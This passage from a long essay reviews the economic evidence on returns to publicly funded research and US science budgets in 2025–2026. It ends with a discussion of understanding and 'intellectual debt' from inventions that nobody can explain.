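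The calculation divides the credit for an approved drug equally among an average of about eight patents. If the drug needed every one of them, each patent would deserve full credit, and the same $10 million would lead to $187 million of sales. With the credit divided, the margin of error on the 0.054 alone allows any value from about $3 million to $44 million.

Sales also overstate what companies gain, because companies have to pay for trials, manufacturing and marketing. If a company kept 30% of its sales after these costs, $23.4 million of sales would leave it with $7 million, which is less than the grants cost. Delay also reduces the value. If the $3.47 billion is a drug's value when it goes on sale, and it goes on sale 15 years after the grant, then at an interest rate of 5% the $23.4 million is worth only about $11 million at the time of the grant.

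The calculation leaves out benefits to patients, which would raise the estimated return. Some studies put a drug's value to society at 4 to 20 times its value to the company that sells it, though other economists think the cost of some treatments cancels much of the benefit. The calculation also leaves out research that helped people without leading to a patent. For these reasons, Azoulay and colleagues declined to give a single rate of return. Their results suggest that the NIH was not wasting its money, but they would not help a government choose between a budget of $30 billion and one of $40 billion.

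### Drugs that drew on low-scoring grants

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by about 40%. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises a study he published in *Science* that year with Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. They used reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller NIH would presumably not have made, and looked for links between those grants and drugs approved this century. The study covered 557 drugs, according to the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

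Patents on 59.4% of the drugs cited NIH-funded research, and 51.4% of the drugs were linked to at least one of the low-scoring grants. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut* reported that Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada were among them. Direct acknowledgements were again much rarer. Patents on about 7% of the drugs acknowledged NIH support, and patents on 2.5% named a low-scoring grant.

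The 51.4% may be high simply because a drug's patents can cite many papers, so a drug that draws on NIH research at all will probably draw on some that reviewers scored poorly. If a drug's patents drew on four grants chosen at random, and 40% of all grants were low-scoring, the chance that at least one of the four was low-scoring would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Among the drugs that cited NIH research, the actual share was 51.4 ÷ 59.4, which is also 87%. The match is partly a coincidence, since drugs differ in how many grants they draw on, but the calculation shows that the figure could be high even if the low-scoring grants were not especially valuable.

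The study is good evidence that companies draw on a wide range of public research, and that reviewers' scores are a poor guide to which research companies will never need. It does not show that half of these drugs would not exist without the funding, because other scientists might have made the same discoveries with other money, and some of the papers may have contributed little. It also leaves out vaccines and other biological drugs.

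### Who benefits from a grant

Medicine may be unusual, because drug companies patent heavily and stay close to academic science. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studies grants that the US Department of Energy makes to small firms. Some states add their own money when a local firm wins one of these grants, so a technology can receive more money just because the winning firms happen to be in those states.

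For every patent that the grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more on average. About 60% of these spillover patents went to other American inventors, and the rest went to inventors abroad. Many of the patents were in technologies very different from those the department had paid for. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which draws on an earlier version of the study, observes that counting such spillovers greatly reduces the cost of each patent. Counting four patents instead of one reduces it by three quarters.

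Myers and Lanahan did not rely on citations, so they could detect influences that left no written trace. But their method can't show whether the other inventors learned anything. A firm that develops a better battery may prompt another firm to patent a charger for it without teaching that firm any chemistry. The grants also paid for developing technology, so the study is better evidence about the spillovers from applied work than about the returns to basic research.

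French data allow a test closer to basic science. In 2010 and 2011 the French government chose 170 groups of public laboratories, out of 436 proposals, to share €1.5 billion. Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues (2025), in *From Public Labs to Private Firms*, estimated how this affected companies nearby. They had to work out which companies were likely to find the research useful, so they compared the journals in which each group published with the journals that each industry's patents cited. Their measure of closeness between a group and an industry is

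closeness = Σ (*a* × *b*),

where *a* is the share of the group's papers that appear in a particular journal, *b* is the share of patent citations to that journal that come from the industry, and the sum covers all journals. Suppose a group publishes half its papers in each of two journals. If electronics firms account for 20% of the patent citations to one and 4% of those to the other, the closeness is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12.

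Each euro that the programme spent on academic research led nearby companies to spend another €0.81 on their own research. The average quality of patents also rose.

The international jury had no information about local industries, which makes it less likely that the government chose laboratories near industries that were about to boom. In the 2022 version of the study, Bergeaud and colleagues also used grades from the funding agency for all the proposals, including rejected ones, to simulate other choices the jury could plausibly have made. Companies responded to the funding laboratories actually received, not to the simulated funding.

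Comparing nearby companies with those farther away can overstate the effect on national spending, because companies near the laboratories may have hired researchers away from companies elsewhere. The extra €0.81 is also a measure of what companies spent on research, not of the value of what they learned.

Much of the benefit reached companies through contracts. In reports that the laboratory groups wrote near the start of the programme, 75% mentioned contracts with companies, such as joint research or shared supervision of doctoral students. Just over half mentioned people moving into companies or founding new ones, and 30% mentioned informal contact. The reports partly described plans, but later data on contracts and job changes showed a similar pattern. A company that signs a contract pays for some of what it learns, so not all of the €0.81 is a response to free knowledge, although the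 government had funded the laboratory that made the contract worth signing.

### When federal money falls

Research funding affects who owns the results as well as how much research gets done. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues matched individual researchers' grants at 22 American universities with their papers, patents and later jobs. They compared what researchers did before and after large, temporary falls in federal funding for their narrow field.

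The cuts led researchers to publish fewer papers and start fewer high-technology companies, but produce more patents. The lost papers tended to be better and more basic than average, while the additional patents more often belonged to private companies. Judged by the number of patents alone, the cuts would appear to have helped innovation.

Private money explains much of this. In an earlier version of the study, Babina, He and colleagues (2020) found that private funding rose as federal funding fell, and that the two had opposite effects. Researchers with a larger share of federal money patented less, were less likely to join an established company and were more likely to stay in universities. A company that funds research has a reason to keep the results for itself that a government agency usually lacks.

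These results suggest that *s*, the share of new knowledge that becomes public in the joint-product model, depends on who pays for the research. Suppose the federal government funds 100 units of research, of which 80 become public. If companies replace every dollar but publish only half of what they learn, public knowledge falls to 50 units even though the amount of research stays the same. The real loss could be larger, because private funding replaced only part of the cut.

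The study covers temporary funding cuts and researchers who already worked in universities. A permanent cut might also keep students from entering the field, and the 22 universities it covers may not represent the rest. But the study shows directly that less public funding led to less published science, which a study that counts only companies' patents can't show.

### Spending on war, space and defence

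Three well-known studies examine American or allied spending aimed at technology, the kind the joint-product argument depends on. They provide good evidence of economic benefits but much weaker evidence about knowledge.

The wartime agency that paid for radar also signed more than 2,000 research contracts with companies and universities. In "America, Jump-Started" (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and technologies that received much of this funding with others that received little. The two groups had shown similar trends in the 1930s. After the war, patenting grew faster where the agency had spent more, and the gap lasted into the 1970s. New high-technology firms and jobs also followed. But the agency chose contractors for their ability, so those places might have grown faster even without the money.

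Patents, firms and jobs measure output rather than knowledge. The study's closest evidence on knowledge is that American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the agency had supported. That may be because inventors learned from the wartime work, or only because they followed the demand for electronics.

In "Moonshot" (2025), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used declassified American intelligence on Soviet space technology to predict which places would win NASA work during the space race for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Manufacturing output, employment and investment rose in space-related industries in those places. The gains were about as large as economists usually find for government spending that involves no research, so they are hard to attribute to new knowledge. Building a road also creates jobs. But a comparison between places would miss the effects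 of knowledge that spread evenly across the country.

Military budgets rise and fall with wars and threats, which gives economists another way to estimate the causal effect of public research funding. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence spending to predict government research funding for industries in a group of rich countries and for individual firms in France. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by roughly 5%, and productivity rose too. Companies also spent more on research when another country's government funded research in their industry. They might have been learning from abroad or just trying to keep up, but the study measures only spending and productivity, so it cannot separate these explanations.

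*Knowledge Spillovers and Local Outcomes*, a study of the US National Laboratories, gives better evidence that knowledge spread. The government founded the laboratories in the 1940s and 1950s and picked the sites largely for security and political reasons. The study compares the chosen counties with the runners-up. Inventors who lived in a laboratory's county but did not work for it patented more. Their patents also moved towards the laboratory's fields of research and cited its patents more often, and a construction boom or a growing population would not explain either change. Even so, citing a patent requires less understanding than explaining why the invention works, and the laboratories did a great deal of science as well as weapons work.

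None of these studies estimates *y*, the knowledge that each dollar spent on technology adds to the public stock. To do so, economists would need to count something closer to scientific understanding, such as papers by outsiders that build on what engineers discovered. Iaria and colleagues did something similar when they traced new scientific words from papers into patents. The economic studies show only that spending on technology has benefited people beyond the contractors, so the historical cases of radar and fermentation remain the main support for the third premise.

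### Papers, people and university inventions

Universities give companies published papers, trained people and inventions, and more funding usually increases all three. Arora and colleagues tried to separate their effects in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, which followed 3,372 publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015.

The variation came from changes in the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set federal agencies' research budgets. These changes affect budgets whether or not the science has become more promising. Companies differ in how much they depend on each agency. A change in the Department of Energy's budget, for instance, affects a company working in fields the department supports more than it affects a drug company.

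The researchers also had to decide which papers, people and inventions were relevant to each company. For papers, they used the fields in which the company's own scientists had published. For university patents, they used the types of technology the company had patented. For people, they used software to compare summaries of doctoral dissertations with summaries of the company's patents. The software matched Arifur Rahman's 2000 MIT dissertation, on the wiring inside computer chips, with patents held by the chip company Lattice. None of those patents cited the dissertation, but Lattice hired Rahman in 2001, and he later invented for the company.

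The table gives the estimated effect on a company of a large increase in each of the three, equal to one standard deviation.

| What increases | Company's patents | Company's scientific papers | Eminent scientists it employs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published university research | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| New PhDs in relevant subjects | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

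New PhDs also raised companies' profits, while university patents lowered them. The fall in profits suggests that university inventions helped a company's competitors, particularly new firms founded to sell the inventions, more often than they helped the company through licensing.

Arora and colleagues concluded that the public science that matters to companies is both rival and excludable. A chemist can't work for two companies in the same hours, and the owner of a university patent can license it to a single company. If they are right, Nelson and Arrow's theory correctly describes papers, which anyone can use, but companies get most of the benefit of public science in other ways, such as hiring scientists and licensing patents.

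Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) illustrates the point with the chef Thomas Keller, who published the recipes of his famous restaurant, the French Laundry, without putting it out of business, because readers didn't have his cooks. Similarly, in Harry Collins's study of lasers, nobody succeeded in building one from publications alone.

This finding conflicts less with the evidence from medicine than it seems to. Azoulay and colleagues counted all private patents in a field, including any by scientists who had trained on NIH grants and then joined companies, so their result doesn't show that companies learned from papers alone. Medicine also appears to differ from other fields. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, the final version of the study by Arora's group, reports a stronger response to publications in the life sciences and among companies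 close to the technological frontier. It also describes the average result more cautiously, as "little direct contemporaneous response".

The qualification "contemporaneous" is important because the working paper reduces the weight of each publication by 15% a year, so after ten years a paper counts for about a fifth of what it did when new. Yet most of the NIH grants from the early 1980s had not led to any patent citations after ten years. A method that gives old papers little weight could easily miss discoveries like the structure of DNA, which took decades to become useful.

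Separating papers from people is also somewhat artificial. Rahman could not have written his dissertation without reading other people's research. The study estimates the effect of more papers with the number of PhDs held constant, so whatever students learn from papers counts as an effect of people. This is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to pay for more papers or more students, but it doesn't mean universities could stop publishing and still train equally useful scientists.

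Companies might also use papers without profiting from them. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found in *First-Mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* that companies earn small returns on average from using public science, especially in crowded fields, because their rivals can use it too. The first company to use a piece of science does better, partly because it can get a broader patent. Nelson and Arrow's theory would predict small returns from knowledge that is free to all. In that case, competition passes the benefits on to customers, and a company has little reason to do more research when another useful paper appears.

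Finally, the study covers only companies listed on the stock market. If a university invention leads a new firm to develop a product that an established company would otherwise have patented, the established company gets fewer patents, but society still gets the product. The 51% fall therefore describes only established companies and doesn't measure what university inventions are worth.

### What this does to the argument

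If companies benefit from public research mostly by hiring scientists and licensing inventions, they already pay for much of that benefit through salaries and fees. The first premise would then be weaker for industry than Nelson and Arrow supposed, and a government that wanted to help established companies would do better to train more scientists than to pay for more papers.

But companies would still have reason to train too few scientists. After leaving Lattice, Rahman developed inventions for Intel and other chip makers, so a company that had paid for his doctorate would have shared the benefits with its rivals. Many students bear some of the cost themselves by living on low stipends in return for higher salaries later. Students are less likely to pay for the part of their training that benefits other people, such as the colleagues they will teach.

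University patents make it easier to collect money for an invention. Many American universities have tried to earn more from their discoveries since a 1980 law encouraged them to patent, and governments that judge universities by their patents also encourage this. But universities that try to earn more this way may be replacing corporate research rather than adding to it.

The finding about people makes the fourth premise more worrying. If companies learn mainly by hiring trained people, a fall in the number of students would hurt them more than if they learned mainly from papers, which a machine could publish. A count of papers wouldn't reveal the loss.

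Companies may have ignored most papers because too few of their people could read them, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would suggest. AI that can search the literature, explain a result and suggest how to use it would make papers more useful to a company without the right specialists. Published knowledge might then matter more to industry than it did between 1980 and 2015, the period Arora and colleagues studied, even if companies hired fewer of the people who produced it.

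## How large the shortfall is, and whether it falls on basic research

Studies of a single programme can show that it paid off, but not whether a whole country spends too little on research. Economists assess that by comparing a country's research spending with the growth of its income or productivity. Most of their estimates imply that research returns several times what it costs. It is harder to establish that the shortfall is worst in basic research, because growth figures don't separate the effects of different kinds of research.

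### What growth implies about the value of research

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagined a country that does no research for one year and then carries on with the same projects a year late. Let *y* be income per person, *x* research spending per person, *g* the growth rate of income, and *r* the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait. The country saves *x*/*y* of a year's income. But it stays a year behind forever, so its income is lower by a proportion *g* in every later year, and a permanent loss of *g* a year is worth *g*/*r* today. The ratio of social benefit to cost is therefore

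(*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*).

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year over the long run, and research and development has averaged about 2.7% of output. At a discount rate of 5%, a country with an income of $100 would save $2.70 by skipping a year's research but lose $1.80 a year forever. That loss is worth $36 today, so each dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefits. The annual loss grows with income, but so does the cost of the research that the country postpones, and the two effects cancel. The benefit per dollar is $6.70 at a discount rate of 10% and $66.70 at 1%.

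Because the ratio uses total spending, it includes money spent on failed projects and on laboratories that duplicated each other's work. When one firm takes customers from another, national output rises only by the net gain. But the calculation assumes that growth would stop if research stopped, so its estimate of research's value can't be used as evidence that research drives growth.

Jones and Summers considered several reasons why 13.3 might be too high. The table applies each of them separately.

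| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Investment in machines and buildings gets credit for a third of growth | $8.90 |
| Companies' net investment counts as a cost of innovation | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost | $4.00 |
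| Venture capital counts as a cost | $12.00 |
| Firms' other spending on innovation counts as a cost | $7.30 |

The delay of 6.5 years is an average based on about three years for development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. Capital investment matters more than this delay. A better microprocessor is useless until someone builds the factory that makes it and the computers that contain it. Such investment costs about 6.3% of output a year. Adding it to the 2.7% spent on research brings the total cost to 9% and the ratio down to 4.

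Some growth may cost nothing. Workers at an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden, became more productive without any apparent investment. If half of all growth were free like this, the lowest figure in the table would fall from $4 to $2.

Other corrections raise the estimate. Price statistics miss some of the improvement in products. If this understates growth by 0.65 percentage points a year, the original estimate of $13.30 rises to $18.10. National output also leaves out most of the value of living longer, which is a main aim of medical research. Jones and Summers settled on about $5 per dollar as a conservative figure.

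These are average returns, while a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know what the next dollar would bring. Additional researchers may duplicate existing work, or may have only the harder problems left to solve. Jones and Summers allowed for both possibilities with two numbers. The first, *σ*, measures how much discovery speeds up when more people do research. If *σ* is 0.45, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery by 37%. The second, *θ*, is higher when past discoveries make new ones easier. The return on the next dollar is then the average return multiplied by

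*σ* / (1 + (*σ* − *θ*)*g*/*r*).

With *σ* at 0.45 and *θ* at 0.5, the next dollar brings $6.10 instead of $13.30. Other values of *σ* and *θ* that fit historical American growth give between $3.70 and $11.40, before the corrections in the table.

Returns on research fall as spending rises, so a high return isn't enough to work out how much more a country should spend. Charles Jones and John Williams estimated in 1998 that the best level of American research spending was at least two to four times the actual level. Their estimate covers all kinds of research.

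### Returns to company and government research

A company's research can help other companies by giving them ideas, or hurt them by taking their customers. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring how similar American firms were in the technologies they patented and in the products they sold. They used changes in federal and state tax credits to isolate research spending that had not risen just because a field was promising. They found that the benefit from ideas was much larger than the loss from rivalry, and estimated the return on a company's research at 55% a year for society and 21% for the company doing it.

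Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied research the US government has funded since the Second World War. A simple comparison of research budgets with later growth is misleading because Congress sometimes raises those budgets because the economy is weak, as it did in 2009. Fieldhouse and Mertens used budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find the motive for 257 large budget changes at five agencies. They excluded 46 made for short-term economic reasons and tracked productivity for 15 years after the others.

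After an increase in civilian research funding, business productivity barely changed for several years and then rose slowly. When the government's stock of research (its past spending less depreciation) grew by 1%, productivity was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. Some of the gain may have come from schools and roads, because state and local governments also built more of them after these increases. After allowing for this, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that each extra dollar in the stock of civilian research added between $1.40 and $2.10 to output every year.

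The preferred estimate is that each additional dollar's worth of research adds $1.71 to output a year. Research goes out of date, so the government has to keep spending to maintain the stock. Official statistics use a depreciation rate of about 16% a year. At a discount rate of 7%, maintaining one dollar's worth forever costs 1 + 0.16/0.07, or $3.29. The additional output is worth 1.71/0.07, or $24.43, about 7.4 times the cost. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, arrived at a similar ratio of 7.6.

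The estimate relies heavily on the space race, because NASA received most of the additional money. Without NASA, the estimated return is much the same, at 160% a year instead of 171%, but the uncertainty range widens from 107–222% to 62–401%. The statistical evidence also becomes marginal without the years around 1960. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable long-run effect of defence research on productivity. Secrecy may be one reason, and the benefits may also take more than 15 years to appear.

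The estimates for company, government and total research fit together well. In the baseline calculation by Jones and Summers, research as a whole returns 67% a year. If civilian government research returns 171% and defence research returns nothing, companies' research would have to return 56% to produce that overall return. Bloom and his colleagues found 55%. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption behind the 67%, that research causes all growth.

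Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, compared government and company research. He matched American patents to listed firms from 1950 to 2020 and used two methods to estimate how much firms gained from research done by others. The first used budget changes caused by wars, the space race and the 1973 oil shock, which affected some agencies more than others. A firm was more exposed to a budget change if it worked on the same technologies as the agency. The second used differences between patent examiners, some of whom approve applications more readily. Examiners get their applications more or less at random, so chance affects how much patented technology there is in a firm's field.

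Using the second method, which treats both kinds of research the same way, Dyèvre found that government research raised other firms' productivity two to three times as much as private research did. Patents from government-funded work were also more than twice as likely to draw on scientific papers, and inventors in a wider range of fields cited them. His sample leaves out unlisted companies, and smaller firms seemed to benefit most from public research, so the effect on the whole economy could be larger than he found. But he traced research through patents, so his results are weak evidence about science that nobody patented.

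Both studies link slower productivity growth to the decline in government research relative to the size of the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s to this decline, and in Dyèvre's model the share is about a third. Fieldhouse told Science|Business that there is a "growing consensus" on this point, though the outlet described the debate as only beginning.

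Much of the benefit of American research funding also goes abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, followed productivity in 69 other countries from 1980 to 2019. Productivity rose after increases in this funding, mainly civilian funding, and the gains were mostly in countries outside the OECD. By a rough calculation, the world gains about twice as much as the United States. If so, a government that spends the right amount for its own citizens will still spend too little for the world as a whole.

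### Whether the shortfall is in basic research

These studies don't isolate basic research. Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that 34 cents of every federal dollar for civilian research goes to basic work, compared with 6 cents of every dollar that companies spend on research. That may help explain why government research appears to return more. But government research differs in other ways too. Agencies often encourage recipients to share their results, and universities use the money to train students.

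These calculations also discount the benefits of basic research more heavily than those of development, because they take longer to arrive. With the delays that Jones and Summers used, a benefit from development keeps 86% of its value after discounting, while one from basic research keeps 37%. A dollar of basic research must therefore produce about 2.3 times as much eventual benefit as a dollar of development to be worth the same.

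*Back to Basics*, a study of French firms, is the best-known attempt to find out whether a country has the right mix of basic and applied research. In its model, basic discoveries spread across industries and make later applied work more productive. *Basically Trapped* (Konrad, 2025) reports the study's main estimates, which are that a basic discovery improves a product by 7.9%, an applied one improves it by 4.9%, and basic discoveries keep making applied work more productive for roughly nine years.

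The earlier two-project example partly explains why the uniform subsidy that Akcigit and colleagues studied favours applied research. The firm's basic project cost 10 and returned only 8. If the government pays 10% of all research costs, the basic project costs the firm 9 and still loses money, while the firm collects a subsidy for a product it would have developed anyway. Across a whole economy, a uniform subsidy can waste money and also do harm, because firms that expand their applied research hire scientists who might have done basic research. Akcigit and colleagues favour public spending on basic research and on its links with companies.

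Konrad extended this approach with a model of an economy in which some firms do basic research and others do applied research of higher or lower quality. All of them compete for a fixed number of skilled workers. A successful basic project raises a product's productivity by 21.9%. A successful applied project raises it by

0.219*ξ* + 0.132(1 − *ξ*),

where *ξ* is the share of active firms that do basic research. With no basic research around it, an applied project therefore brings a gain of 13.2%. The table gives the effects of a subsidy worth 1% of national output, with welfare measured in terms of consumption.

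| Research that gets the subsidy | Firms doing basic research | Annual growth | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.27% | – |
| All research | 0.3% | 2.35% | 0.61% |
| Applied research only | 0.2% | 2.35% | 0.59% |
| Basic research only | 11.2% | 2.52% | 3.64% |

When only basic research gets the subsidy, firms innovate slightly less often, but each innovation is larger. As *ξ* rises from 0.3% to 11.2%, the gain from an applied project increases from 13.2% to 14.2%. Subsidizing only basic research improves welfare about six times as much as spreading the same amount of money across all research.

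The "trap" in the title comes from the shortage of skilled workers. Konrad imagined a planner who decides how intensively each type of firm does research and when it should close. Starting from the free market, the planner moved workers into good applied research and left almost none for basic research, because there was too little basic research to begin with for its spillovers to be worth much. After a small subsidy had drawn more firms into basic research, the planner expanded that research instead, and the potential gain in welfare rose from about 5% to 15%.

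The numbers in Konrad's model are much less reliable than its logic. He took most of them from a study of American firms between 1987 and 1997 and others from the French study, and he guessed the share of new firms that do basic research. He chose the formula for spillovers because it was simple. When he gave basic research 20 times the weight in that formula, the gain from the subsidy rose from 3.64% to 18%. Almost no firm in his free market does basic research, but real companies pay for about a third of American basic research. This suggests the model leaves out some of their reasons for doing it. Konrad describes the paper as preliminary.

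Both models therefore place the shortfall mainly in basic research, but they assume that basic research has wider spillovers. The French data give some support to that assumption. No comparable study directly estimates the return on basic research for the United States.

### The case against public funding

Terence Kealey, the biochemist whose views Nelson disputed, thinks governments need not fund science at all. He argues that Britain and then the United States became the richest countries in the world while their governments paid for little research. American income per person also grew about as fast in the century before the federal government became a major funder of research in the 1940s as it did afterwards. If public science returned many times its cost, we would expect such a large increase in spending to have noticeably raised the growth rate.

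The OECD appeared to confirm this in *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries* (2003). It compared member countries between 1971 and 1998 and found that business research was associated with faster growth, while public-sector research was, if anything, associated with slower growth. The OECD suggested that public laboratories might be using scientists and other resources that companies would have used better.

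In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that a sudden increase in government research spending partly bids up the pay of existing scientists, because most research spending goes on salaries and training a scientist takes years. He found that federal spending had raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, and that the usual estimates of what the spending achieves might be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that receive no federal money also have to pay the higher salaries, so they may do less research.

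Kealey's point about American growth is his strongest because it doesn't depend on complicated statistics. The best reply is that ideas may be getting harder to find. Jones and Summers cite evidence that countries need more and more research to keep growth steady. If so, growth would have slowed without the extra spending. That is plausible, but it would mean that a given amount of research now produces less growth than it used to. Productivity growth also slowed after the government cut back its research in the 1970s, as Fieldhouse and Mertens would predict, although many other things changed in that decade.

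Other objections to the OECD's comparison are stronger. If half the benefits of a country's public research go abroad, comparing growth between countries will understate what the research is worth. The benefits are also slow to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens detected them clearly only after 8 to 15 years, and the OECD itself warned that its method could easily miss the slow effects of basic knowledge. Public research also includes defence work, which may do little for productivity.

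More recent evidence mostly contradicts the critics' claim that public money displaces private money. The French programme that Bergeaud and colleagues studied led companies to spend another €0.81 for each euro of academic funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens found a smaller response to American civilian research, with companies adding up to 20 cents to their own stock of research for each federal dollar. Defence research fits the critics' account better. Companies added up to 85 cents per federal dollar in the first five years or so, but their stock of research later fell by up to 88 cents per dollar.

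Goolsbee's finding is compatible with high returns. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured how productivity changed for each dollar the government spent on research, so their estimate already includes any money that went to higher pay as part of the cost. They also found that after civilian funding rose enough to increase the government's stock of research by 1%, the number of researchers grew by up to 0.5%, and about ten years later the number of people earning doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1% higher. Higher pay may have encouraged some of them to train. But a sudden increase in funding would probably achieve less than a gradual one, and a government that wants more research should also admit or train more researchers.

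None of these replies proves that a government would spend additional money as well as it has in the past. The space programme had unusual political support and a clear goal, and the next funding increase might have neither.

### American science budgets in 2025 and 2026

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by 57%, from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, and the National Institutes of Health by about 40%. Congress largely rejected these cuts. In early 2026 it passed laws that gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, a cut of roughly 3%, and the NIH about $48.7 billion, slightly more than the year before.

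Many scientists lost funding anyway, because agencies have some freedom in how they spend what Congress gives them. In 2025 the NIH and NSF cancelled thousands of grants, although they later restored some. In August the Supreme Court allowed the NIH to end grants worth about $783 million while a lawsuit continued. The NIH also began paying for more of its multi-year grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for new projects even though its yearly spending stays the same. The OECD's early estimate is that the US government's research budget fell 7.9% in real terms in 2025. That figure includes defence, so it doesn't show how much of the loss fell on basic research.

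Economists have estimated the effects of large cuts to public research funding, though none of these estimates is for the budget that Congress passed. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office calculated that a lasting 10% cut in the NIH's funding of outside laboratory research would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%, or two a year. The full effect would take about 30 years. Economists at American University estimated in the same year that cutting public research spending by a quarter would reduce the country's output by 3.8% in the long run.

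Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that each dollar of civilian research is worth $7.40 in future output. At that rate, one year of the NSF cut that Congress avoided, about $5.2 billion, would have cost the country roughly $38 billion. This figure could be far too high or too low, because the estimated return comes largely from NASA, while the NSF mainly funds basic research at universities.

Official forecasts may understate such losses. In a working paper summarised by AAU, the association of research universities, Theresa Gullo, Benjamin Page, David Weiner and Heidi Williams argue that the Congressional Budget Office treats research like any other public investment, although research appears to yield substantially higher returns than roads and buildings. They also see no basis for the standard assumption that public research is less productive than private research.

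Congress also authorised much larger research budgets in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but later spending laws did not provide all the money. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates that fully funding the act would raise American productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more. It also finds that when the government reduced its deficits in recent decades, most of the research cuts fell on defence, while civilian research was largely spared or even grew. Fieldhouse and Mertens expect cuts to civilian research to do more damage. If the delays they measured still hold, a cut made in 2026 would have little visible effect on productivity until the 2030s.

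## Inventions that arrive without an explanation

Cuts to science budgets would do more harm if spending on technology also stopped producing knowledge, as the fourth premise predicts. Machines now design proteins and pick out antibiotics, sometimes without anyone knowing why the results work. To judge how often this happens, we need a test of whether people understand an invention, and cases where we can check who learned what.

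### How to tell whether someone understands

The definition of understanding used so far comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. In their view, a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". De Regt's standard example is a gas in a sealed container. Anyone who pictures the gas as tiny moving particles can see that heating it will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often. A program that printed the exact pressure at every temperature would be more accurate, but a person could read its output without gaining that picture.

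Krenn, Pollice and colleagues chose this definition in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) because it lets an observer test for understanding by looking at what scientists can do. Suppose a machine discovered the best battery material yet. Chemists would understand it only if they could use the principle behind it in other settings without a computer. An examiner might ask them to predict the effect of replacing the material's lithium with sodium, then check their answer by experiment.

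*Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses that, for de Regt, a theory's intelligibility depends partly on the skills of the scientists using it. A design that baffles one group may therefore be clear to another. A community could also lose its understanding of an unchanged theory if it stopped training people to use it.

Krenn and his co-authors also proposed a test for machines. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both on a range of problems. The teacher passes if the referee can't tell their explanations apart by quality. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, concede that nobody could run this test on a large scale. For the argument about funding, though, the student's score matters more than the teacher's. People learn from microscopes, which have no understanding, and *Speculative Exploration on the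 Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) points out that a machine may not need any understanding of its own for people to learn from it.

### Intellectual debt

People were using things they could not explain long before AI. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for what builds up when answers come first and explanations later. His main example is aspirin. He dates its explanation to 1995, when researchers worked out in atomic detail how it disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, rather than to John Vane's 1971 work on prostaglandins. The enzyme turned out to have two forms, and companies used this knowledge to design painkillers such as celecoxib that mainly block the form involved in inflammation. Some other drugs are still unexplained. According to its leaflet, modafinil, which keeps people awake, works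 by an unknown mechanism.

Zittrain accepts that such debts are often worth taking on, since it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. But he worries that people can't predict how something unexplained will behave in unusual conditions. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image-recognition system then identified it as guacamole. Unexplained things can also interact. A hundred drugs form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, far too many to test one by one. A pharmacologist who knows that two drugs depend on the same liver enzyme can check that pair first.

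He worries most that companies may be content with answers alone and keep them from the academics who would want to explain them. He suggests that society keep a "balance sheet" of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones most need explaining.

Whether AI increases the backlog of unexplained inventions depends on whether it speeds up explanation as much as invention. Suppose inventors produce *a* unexplained inventions per year, and researchers explain a share *q* of the backlog each year. The backlog eventually settles at *a*/*q*. With 10 new inventions per year and 5% of the backlog explained, it settles at 200. If AI raises *a* to 100 and *q* stays the same, the backlog grows toward 2,000. If AI also raises *q* to 50%, the backlog stays at 200.

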